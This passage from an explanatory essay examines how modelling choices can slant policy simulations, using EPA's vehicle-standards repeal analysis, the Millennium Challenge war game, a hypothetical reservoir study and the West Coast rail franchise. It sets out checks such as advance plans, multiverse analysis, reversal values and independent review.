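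Tsai (2026), in *EPA's deregulatory claim doesn't survive its own cost-benefit analysis*, points out that oil was trading at $106 by April because of the war with Iran. One month's price is weak evidence about the average price through 2055, but it shows that a high price was worth including.

**Years of fuel.** The choice between 2.5 years and a lifetime is harder to judge. EPA cites six studies of the share of future fuel costs that buyers consider when deciding what to pay for a car. The main estimates range from 16% to 101%. If buyers ignore most of the cost because they aren't paying attention, they still have to pay for the fuel, so the analysis should count all of it. But if they have good reasons to pass up an efficient car, such as slower acceleration, the standards force them to give up something they value, and that hidden loss offsets some of the fuel savings. EPA roughly allows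 for this possibility by counting only 2.5 years.

Tsai gives the example of a car that saves $100 of fuel a year for eight years, which is worth about $600 today at 7%. A buyer who would pay only $130 extra for it still saves $600. This is a good objection if the car is equally good in every other way, but researchers disagree about whether it is. One of the six studies, from 2023, found that buyers value performance about three times as much as a comparable gain in fuel economy, so a more efficient car can leave them slightly worse off. Another, from 2025 with the same lead author, found that tighter standards between 2012 and 2022 had made buyers better off.

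EPA accepts that both explanations are probably partly right. It calls the two ways of counting a "bounding exercise", meaning that the truth should lie between them. At reference fuel prices and a 3% discount rate, the range runs from a loss of $180 billion to a gain of $790 billion. Repeal breaks even if about 81% of the later fuel costs are a real loss to drivers (the $790 billion gain divided by the $970 billion difference between the two results). With low fuel prices or a 7% discount rate, repeal produces a net gain at any percentage.

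The shorter period is especially hard to defend for lorries. EPA assumes in its own model that lorry operators will buy technology that takes up to ten years to pay for itself, but the 2.5-year scenarios include only the first two and a half years of their fuel costs. The agency acknowledges the mismatch and says that counting more years for heavy vehicles would make repeal look more expensive.

### What the four scenarios leave out

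None of the four scenarios puts a money value on climate damage or on harm to health from dirtier air, although EPA estimates that repeal will add 8.3 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases by 2055. In the final rule, EPA says it left out the health effects of soot and ozone because its earlier single figures gave the public false confidence, and that it will report the emissions without a money value until it trusts the modelling. Uncertainty is a good reason to give a wide range, but leaving an effect out counts it as exactly zero in the total, which implies more precision than the figures EPA dropped.

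We can estimate how much the missing climate damage matters by dividing each gain by the extra emissions. The estimate is rough because it ignores when the emissions occur.

| Scenario, at 3% | Net gain | Cost of carbon at which the gain disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Low fuel prices, lifetime fuel | $250 billion | $30 a tonne |
| Reference fuel prices, 2.5 years of fuel | $790 billion | $95 a tonne |
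| Low fuel prices, 2.5 years of fuel | $920 billion | $111 a tonne |

All three remain gains with the first Trump administration's figure of $7. The first becomes a loss with the $51 that the Biden administration used in 2021, and all three become losses with the $190 from 2023.

The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026), a report for members of Congress, compares EPA's analyses of repeal with those from 2024, when the agency adopted its latest standards. In 2024, EPA estimated net benefits of about $2 trillion from the car and van rules and $280 billion from the lorry rules. It also estimated that the rules would together cut emissions by 8,225 million tonnes, which is almost exactly the increase it now expects from repeal. But the later analyses left out the benefits to health and the climate that EPA had counted in 2024. They also used different assumptions about matters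 such as tax credits and demand for electric cars, so the omission doesn't account for the whole gap in the results.

*Losing the Endangerment Finding*, by the American research institute Resources for the Future, adds back climate damage, air pollution and more of the fuel costs. It finds that repealing the standards for light vehicles alone would cost at least $700 billion by 2050.

### Who was cherry-picking?

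EPA published all four scenarios, including the one in which repeal loses money. It also changed several inputs after public criticism. The draft had simply cut petrol prices by $1 a gallon in one scenario, and EPA replaced that with the government forecaster's low-price case. The draft also had a 30-page appendix arguing that buyers prefer petrol cars. *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback* (Guillén and Chemnick, 2026) reports that the White House's regulatory office inserted the appendix in the last days of the review. EPA left it out of the final version.

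The announcement was much more selective. Its $1.3 trillion figure counts only the savings, so it isn't the net result of any scenario. The fact sheet also says that repeal saves more than $2,400 per vehicle, which is true only in the scenarios with low fuel prices. At reference prices the figure is $2,330. The difference is small, but readers can't tell from the fact sheet that the larger number depends on low fuel prices.

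When reporters asked about the scenario with a $180 billion loss, an EPA spokesperson warned against "cherry-picking one projected scenario out of many", according to the Daily Herald's *Trump says climate repeal saves $1.3 trillion. The EPA's math differs*. The warning is sound, and it applies to critics who quote only the $180 billion, though they have a reason to prefer that scenario, since former EPA officials told the reporters that it comes closest to the agency's usual method. It applies even more to the claimed $1.3 trillion in savings. The Regulatory Review's *EPA's Repeal of the Endangerment Finding Will Cost Society* (2026) criticizes the head of EPA for promoting that figure at the White House without mentioning almost $1.5 trillion in costs.

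The government used the $1.3 trillion figure to present the repeal but defended the decision on other grounds. EPA says it "has not relied upon any aspect" of the impact analysis to justify the rule. It argues that the Clean Air Act gives it no power to regulate vehicle emissions in response to global climate change, and that the standards would be futile because even eliminating all greenhouse gas emissions from American vehicles would barely affect global temperature. EPA used climate modelling for the second argument, but neither argument depends on fuel prices or on how many years of fuel to count. The agency could have found a loss in all four scenarios and still repealed the standards on the same grounds.

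### A war game with changed rules

People can also steer a simulation while it is running. In the summer of 2002 the US military held Millennium Challenge, a war game that combined computer simulation with live exercises, involved more than 13,000 people and cost about $250 million. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy side, representing a country in the Persian Gulf. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that the Americans couldn't intercept them, then attacked first with missiles and small boats. In the simulation he sank 16 American ships, including an aircraft carrier.

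The organisers put the ships back and carried on. Van Riper said they also told his side to switch on its air-defence radars where the Americans could destroy them, and stopped it from firing on aircraft bringing in troops. He gave up his command partway through and complained that the organisers had scripted an American victory. He feared that the military would then treat its new methods of fighting as proven.

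Senior officers denied that anyone had rigged the result. They described the event as a set of experiments, many of which needed real troops who were available only on certain days. General Peter Pace, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that it was better to restore a defeated force and learn from 13 more days than to leave it idle. But the military's own final report, which became public years later, acknowledged that the organisers had restricted the enemy side so much that the ending was scripted.

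Both accounts can be largely true. Refloating the ships was a sensible way to let thousands of people practise landings and test their communications. But once the organisers had limited what the enemy could do, the American victory was no longer evidence that the new methods would beat a real enemy. The best evidence on that question came from the first attack, before they changed the rules, though it was only one run of a flawed simulation.

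### When a parameter expresses a value

Some of the disputed inputs are facts that nobody knows yet, such as the price of oil in 2040 or whether drivers lose something they value when they buy a more efficient car. Evidence can show that a modeller's choice of such an input was wrong, so it is reasonable to call the choice biased if it departs from the evidence.

The rate of time preference is different because no measurement could show which value is right. At 1.5% a year, the welfare of someone living 100 years from now counts for about 23% as much as that of someone alive today, even if they are equally rich. Stern would treat the two people equally, while others think it natural to care more about people closer to us. Pindyck calls the rate a "policy parameter", which policymakers have to choose, and thinks economists have little to say about which choice is ethical. He notes that the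 rate could even be negative if a government thought its citizens' great-grandchildren deserved more weight than the citizens themselves.

Other parameters mix facts with values. The number η partly describes how much people dislike risk, which economists can study, but it also reflects how much weight a government gives to inequality between generations. Whether to count damage in other countries is almost entirely a question of values.

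Anyone who runs these models has to choose such numbers, so choosing them isn't in itself bias. No choice is neutral, even a rate taken from financial markets, because people who save and borrow today set that rate and people born in 2100 have no say in it. A newly elected government can also reasonably change such a number, since voters may have chosen that government partly for its values.

A value judgment becomes bias when someone picks the number to get the answer they want. A council might sincerely believe that the right discount rate is 2%, or that it is 7%. But if it uses 2% for a reservoir it wants and 7% for a flood wall it doesn't want, neither rate reflects how much it cares about the town's future residents.

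## Checks against a result chosen in advance

A council can make it harder for a consultant to hide inputs chosen to produce a particular result, even though it can't tell which result the consultant was hoping for. The first check comes before anyone runs the model, while nobody yet knows which inputs will favour the reservoir.

### A plan written before the runs

The council and the modeller should agree on four things in writing before the first run.

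| Part of the plan | What it might say for the reservoir |
|---|---|
| Question | Is the town better off if it starts the reservoir now than if it never builds one? |
| Measure | Benefits minus costs in today's money, with and without the lost farmland |
| Ranges | Discount rate of 2% to 4%, water worth £4 million to £6 million a year, benefits counted to year 40 or year 60 |
| Stopping rule | 1,000 runs of each option, then no changes except to fix errors |

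The stopping rule matters because a modeller who keeps testing as runs accumulate is increasingly likely to find an effect that isn't there. Suppose a leaflet has no effect on water use, and the modeller compares runs with and without it using a test that wrongly finds an effect 5% of the time. If the modeller tests after each of ten equal batches of runs and stops at the first apparent effect, the chance of finding one rises to about 19%.

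The plan should also require the same checks on every result, so that nobody rechecks only the disappointing ones. *The AQuA Book* (Government Analysis Function, 2025), the UK government's guidance for analysts, asks commissioners to sign off both the specification and the design. Analysts then log each assumption with its likely effect, its date, the reason for it, and who approved it. A reviewer can use the log to see whether the discount rate changed before or after the first unwelcome result.

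A modeller could still run the simulations in secret before writing the plan. The council can make this harder by choosing some of the ranges itself, or by withholding the builders' quotes until everyone has signed. If the modeller later has a good reason to depart from the plan, the report should give both the planned and revised results.

### Every defensible combination

After the runs, the modeller can publish the result of every combination of defensible choices, which researchers call a multiverse analysis. The reservoir study in the previous section involved four choices with two options each, which makes 16 versions. The table gives the net result of each in millions of pounds.

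| Discount rate and last year counted | Water worth £6m a year | Water worth £4m a year | £6m, minus farmland | £4m, minus farmland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, year 60 | 31 | −12 | −9 | −52 |
| 2%, year 40 | −13 | −42 | −53 | −82 |
| 4%, year 60 | −31 | −54 | −71 | −94 |
| 4%, year 40 | −48 | −65 | −88 | −105 |

Only the consultant's version shows a gain, and the middle result is a loss of about £53 million. A council that saw this table would ask why the consultant chose the version in the top left corner.

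As with the school closures, the share of versions that show a gain isn't a probability. It also depends on the list of options, which is slanted here because every alternative to the consultant's choices makes the reservoir look worse. If the council also allows a discount rate of 1%, it gets eight more versions, four of which show a gain, and the share rises from one in 16 to five in 24.

In a larger study, the modeller can run a random sample of the combinations and use Sobol indices to rank the choices by how much each affects the result. If the agents are language models, the choices should include the wording and layout of their profiles, as in the audits described earlier.

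### The value that reverses the conclusion

For each important input, the modeller can also report the value at which the recommendation changes. If the consultant's other choices stay the same, the reservoir breaks even when the water is worth about £4.6 million a year, or when the council counts benefits until about year 45. Councillors may have a firm opinion about whether the town will still be using the reservoir in year 45, even if they have none about discounting.

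A reader can sometimes estimate a reversal value from published totals. In EPA's analysis of the vehicle standards, with a 3% discount rate and lifetime fuel costs, repeal loses $180 billion when oil costs $91 a barrel and gains $250 billion when it costs $47. If the result changes in a straight line between those prices, it reaches zero at about $73:

47 + (91 − 47) × 250 / (250 + 180) ≈ 73

This method assumes that the line is straight and that one price can represent a forecast that changes from year to year. If the higher forecast averages about $75 over the whole period instead of $91, the same method puts the reversal near $63. EPA could find where the reversal occurs by running its model at a few prices in between.

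For the reservoir, drawing a straight line between two results gives the wrong break-even discount rate. The reservoir gains £31 million at a rate of 2% and loses £31 million at 4%, so the line crosses zero at 3%. The reservoir actually breaks even at about 2.8%, and at 3% it loses nearly £6 million.

A reversal value also depends on the other inputs. If EPA counts only 2.5 years of fuel costs, repeal shows a gain at both oil prices, so no price between them reverses the conclusion. The modeller should repeat the calculation with a few different values for the other inputs that matter most. But a reversal value doesn't depend on the range chosen for the input itself. The reservoir stops being worth its cost at a discount rate of 2.8%, even if a consultant leaves 4% out of the table of rates.

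### Seven rules for an auditor

Andrea Saltelli and Silvio Funtowicz describe a broader check in Issues in Science and Technology called sensitivity auditing, which has seven rules. They compare it to a tax audit because it takes place after the modellers have finished, when somebody wants to use the results for policy.

1. Use models to clarify, not to obscure. The auditor asks who owns the model, what they stand to gain, and whether an informed outsider could assess it. One model of the Yucca Mountain waste site had 286 interacting parts.
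2. Hunt for assumptions, including those that the modellers have stopped noticing. The economist John Kay pointed out that anyone using the British transport department's method had to supply the value of people's time in 13 activities, both today and in 2053.
3. Detect pseudoscience, by which they mean misstating the uncertainty to get a preferred result. A common sign is false precision, as with the museum guard who says a fossil is 60 million and nine years old because it was 60 million years old when he started the job.
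4. Find the sensitive assumptions before critics do. The Stern Review's authors analysed the effect of their discount rate only after Nordhaus had criticised it, by which time a reader could reasonably wonder why they had chosen it.
5. Be transparent, so that people affected by the decision can understand the analysis and, if possible, repeat it.
6. Do the right sums, as well as doing the sums right. In one English study of flooding, years of modelling had overlooked the option of storing water upstream, partly because the software filled in every hollow so that water always ran downhill. The option emerged when local people joined the modellers.
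7. Don't change only one input at a time. With ten inputs, runs of that kind all stay inside a ball that fills about 0.25% of the space of possible combinations. (This is the volume of a ten-dimensional ball divided by that of the cube around it, or π⁵ / (5! × 2¹⁰).)

A reviewer with access to the model and its documents can check most of these. The first and third are harder to check because they partly concern motives. Someone who reports too many digits may have copied them from a spreadsheet. For the sixth, the reviewer must talk to people outside the modelling team, since the team may not know what it has missed.

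*Five ways to ensure that models serve society* (Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues, 2020), a manifesto published during the pandemic, also covers how politicians and the public use models. Its advice to them is to mind a model's assumptions, hubris, framing, consequences and unknowns. The first three overlap with the audit. For example, three of its authors found that estimates of how much land farmers will irrigate vary more than fivefold when all the uncertain inputs change together.

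The last two are newer. Minding the consequences means noticing how a single striking number affects a debate. Report 9's figure of 510,000 deaths became famous, although the Imperial team's results ranged from 410,000 to 550,000 when it varied just one parameter. Even 410,000 would have supported the same strategy. Minding the unknowns means admitting when a question can't be answered with a number, as the American government scientist Anthony Fauci did when a politician pressed him for one. A reviewer can't check for these good habits as easily as for a missing sensitivity analysis.

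### Honest analysts also disagree

Even a team with no preferred answer produces only one of the many results it could have reached. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) gave the same international survey data to 161 researchers in 73 teams and asked each team to test whether immigration reduces public support for government social policies. The estimated effects ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

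The organisers then recorded every decision they could identify in each team's work. Breznau and colleagues report that these decisions explained less than 5% of the variation in the numbers, and that the researchers' expertise and prior beliefs barely predicted their results.

*A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight* (Engzell, 2023) argues that this sounds worse than it is. The data had six measures of support for social policy, on matters as different as pensions and housing, so the teams were really testing several hypotheses. Much of the variation was between results from the same team, and most results were close to zero. The organisers agree in *Reply to Engzell* (Breznau and Rinke, 2023) that researchers should specify hypotheses carefully, but say they wanted to reproduce a common situation in social science, where a team receives a general hypothesis and some data that seem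 suitable.

An earlier exercise asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, and their answers also differed widely. Auspurg and Brüderl (2021) reanalysed it in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?* and concluded that the main cause was an unclear question. Commissioners often give modellers similarly unclear questions, such as "Would a ban on watering lawns work?" A question such as "How many litres a day would a ban save per household in July and August, compared with no ban?" leaves much less room for interpretation.

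It is less clear whether researchers' politics affected the immigration results. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, analysed 71 of the teams and reported that politics did affect them. Their working paper, *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration*, reports that teams that favoured immigration found more positive effects, and that teams with strong views either way used methods that other participants rated lower. But Auspurg and Brüderl, in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, found that the link depends on a coding error, which had effectively removed 80 results from four teams that contradicted it.

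These teams were analysing surveys. Simulation involves more choices, so modellers would probably differ at least as much. A council facing an expensive decision can give two or three teams the same precise question and data, and keep them from seeing one another's work until all have finished. If they value the reservoir at £20 million, −£15 million and −£60 million, the council learns how much the estimates vary between teams, which it could not have learned from one team's £31 million. Another advantage, according to LMU Munich, is that one or a few authors no longer decide which choices count as defensible. But the teams may share mistakes, as can happen with combined forecasts.

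### The West Coast rail franchise

In 2012 Britain's Department for Transport invited bids to run trains on the West Coast Main Line. To guard against the winner going bankrupt, it planned to make a risky bidder's parent company promise a loan, and it told bidders how a model would determine the amount. Officials would run each bid through 500 simulated economic futures and increase the loan until the bid failed in an acceptably small share of them. An internal paper set the limit at 4.4%, or 22 futures.

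The Laidlaw Inquiry (2012) found that officials had built the model for a different purpose and overlooked that its results didn't include inflation, which made the loan figures nearly 50% too low. The committee that set the loans then replaced the published method with its own view of a suitable amount and treated bidders inconsistently. Reviewers had identified serious risks, but finishing on time took priority. The department announced a winner in August and cancelled the competition in October. Out-Law, a legal news service, put the cost of reimbursing the four bidders at about £40 million.

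The inquiry found no evidence of deliberate bias against Virgin, one of the losing bidders, although it couldn't fully search officials' emails. Errors this large can therefore happen even if nobody wants a particular answer. Because the method had been published in advance, the inquiry could show that the committee hadn't followed it.

The failure led to Macpherson's *Review of quality assurance* (2013), which examined models across government. A working group then produced the first Aqua Book in 2015. The current edition, from 2025, requires separate people to do the analysis and to check it, even for quick work. It also calls for departments to publish an annual list of their most important models. The amount of checking depends on the stakes and on how complicated or novel the analysis is, so a routine estimate may need only a colleague's review.

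Departments have been slow to follow such advice. The National Audit Office's *Financial modelling in government* (2022) looked for public information on 75 important models and found none for 45 of them. In the cases it studied closely, the checker usually worked in the same team as the analyst, and departments generally presented a best estimate with little analysis of how wrong it might be.

The energy department trains checkers on a model with errors planted in it. A commissioner could also plant errors to estimate how many real ones a review has missed. If reviewers find eight of ten planted errors and 12 real ones, and they spot both kinds at the same rate, there were probably about 15 real errors, of which three remain. The estimate is too low if real errors are harder to spot than planted ones.

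### Who controls the validation?

The Aqua Book separates the checker from the analyst but not from the commissioner. On small projects, the same person may commission the work and check it. Separating the checker from the analyst protects against an analyst's mistakes much better than against a minister who wants a particular answer.

Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, argue that whoever commissions a simulation should not control its validation. This rule falls under accountability, the last of their three conditions for using language-model agents in policy. They also argue that the official record should name who commissioned the simulation, who chose the scenarios and who validated it, and that the people affected should have a formal way to challenge its use.

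Modellers also shouldn't present simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical findings, because past discrimination shaped the records they would use to test them. If past policy kept immigrants out of certain jobs, a model could match the employment records perfectly and still be a poor guide to what immigrants would do under a fairer policy. Where modellers can't validate the simulation with the group concerned, they should leave the group out of its scope and say so prominently.

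The remaining condition is that modellers shouldn't simulate people without their participation. Residents would help choose the scenarios and measures before anyone builds the model, instead of only commenting on the results. The flood study suggests this can make the analysis better as well as fairer. But Luo and his co-authors go too far in treating any conflict between the model and a community's own reports as a failure of the model. People can be wrong about their own behaviour, so the council should check both the model and the reports against measurements, such as water meter readings.

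### What the checks cost and which ones work

Running all 16 versions of the reservoir study takes seconds, but a second modelling team might cost £100,000. If building the reservoir by mistake would lose the town £31 million, the team is worth hiring when it has more than about a 1 in 300 chance of preventing that mistake. It would make no sense to hire the team to check a £50,000 leaflet campaign, because the check would cost more than the campaign.

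A more serious objection is that checks cause delay, and a council may have only days to act. In that case, it can check the riskiest assumptions first and state which checks it skipped. But skipping checks doesn't always save time. The transport department kept to its timetable, then had to cancel the competition seven weeks after announcing the winner.

Publishing every result does little on its own, because few people will open the appendix. EPA published all four of its scenarios, but its announcement gave only the savings. A council can require any announcement that quotes a result to include the range and the main reversal value.

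The hardest objection is that people can also choose the ranges to get the result they want, as the 1% discount rate showed. The council can ask supporters and opponents of the reservoir each to propose ranges, with evidence for them. But opponents of any action can keep adding extreme assumptions until the results seem to support no conclusion. *The multiplicity of analysis strategies jeopardizes replicability* warns that people can use contradictory results to make a whole body of research look unreliable, and notes that opponents of climate regulation have argued this way for years. Requiring evidence for each range limits this problem but doesn't remove it.

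Independent review is the check with the best evidence behind it. When the National Audit Office audited one department's accounts for 2020–21, it found errors of £800 million and £45 million in two models that no independent reviewer had checked. The department corrected both before publishing the accounts. Outsiders also found the coding error in the study of researchers' politics. Neither case shows how many errors reviewers miss.

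There is some evidence that a precise question makes analysts' results more alike, and the flood study is one good example of what local people can contribute. The case for advance plans, multiverse analysis and reversal values in simulation rests mostly on reasoning. These methods make a slanted choice easier to see, but it is uncertain how often officials who see it will decide differently. Luo and colleagues argue for their conditions but don't test them.

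### Questions to put to any simulation

- What decision is it for, and which result would change that decision?
- Who paid for it, who built it, and who checked it?
- What did the team write down before the first run, and what did it change afterwards?
- How many versions did it run, and what did the others show?
- At what value of each important input does the recommendation reverse?
- What does the model leave out, and which way would that push the result?
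- How large were its errors on data that nobody used to build it, and did it beat a simple rule?
- Which inputs are value judgements, and who made them?
- Can the people it simulates see the results and challenge them?
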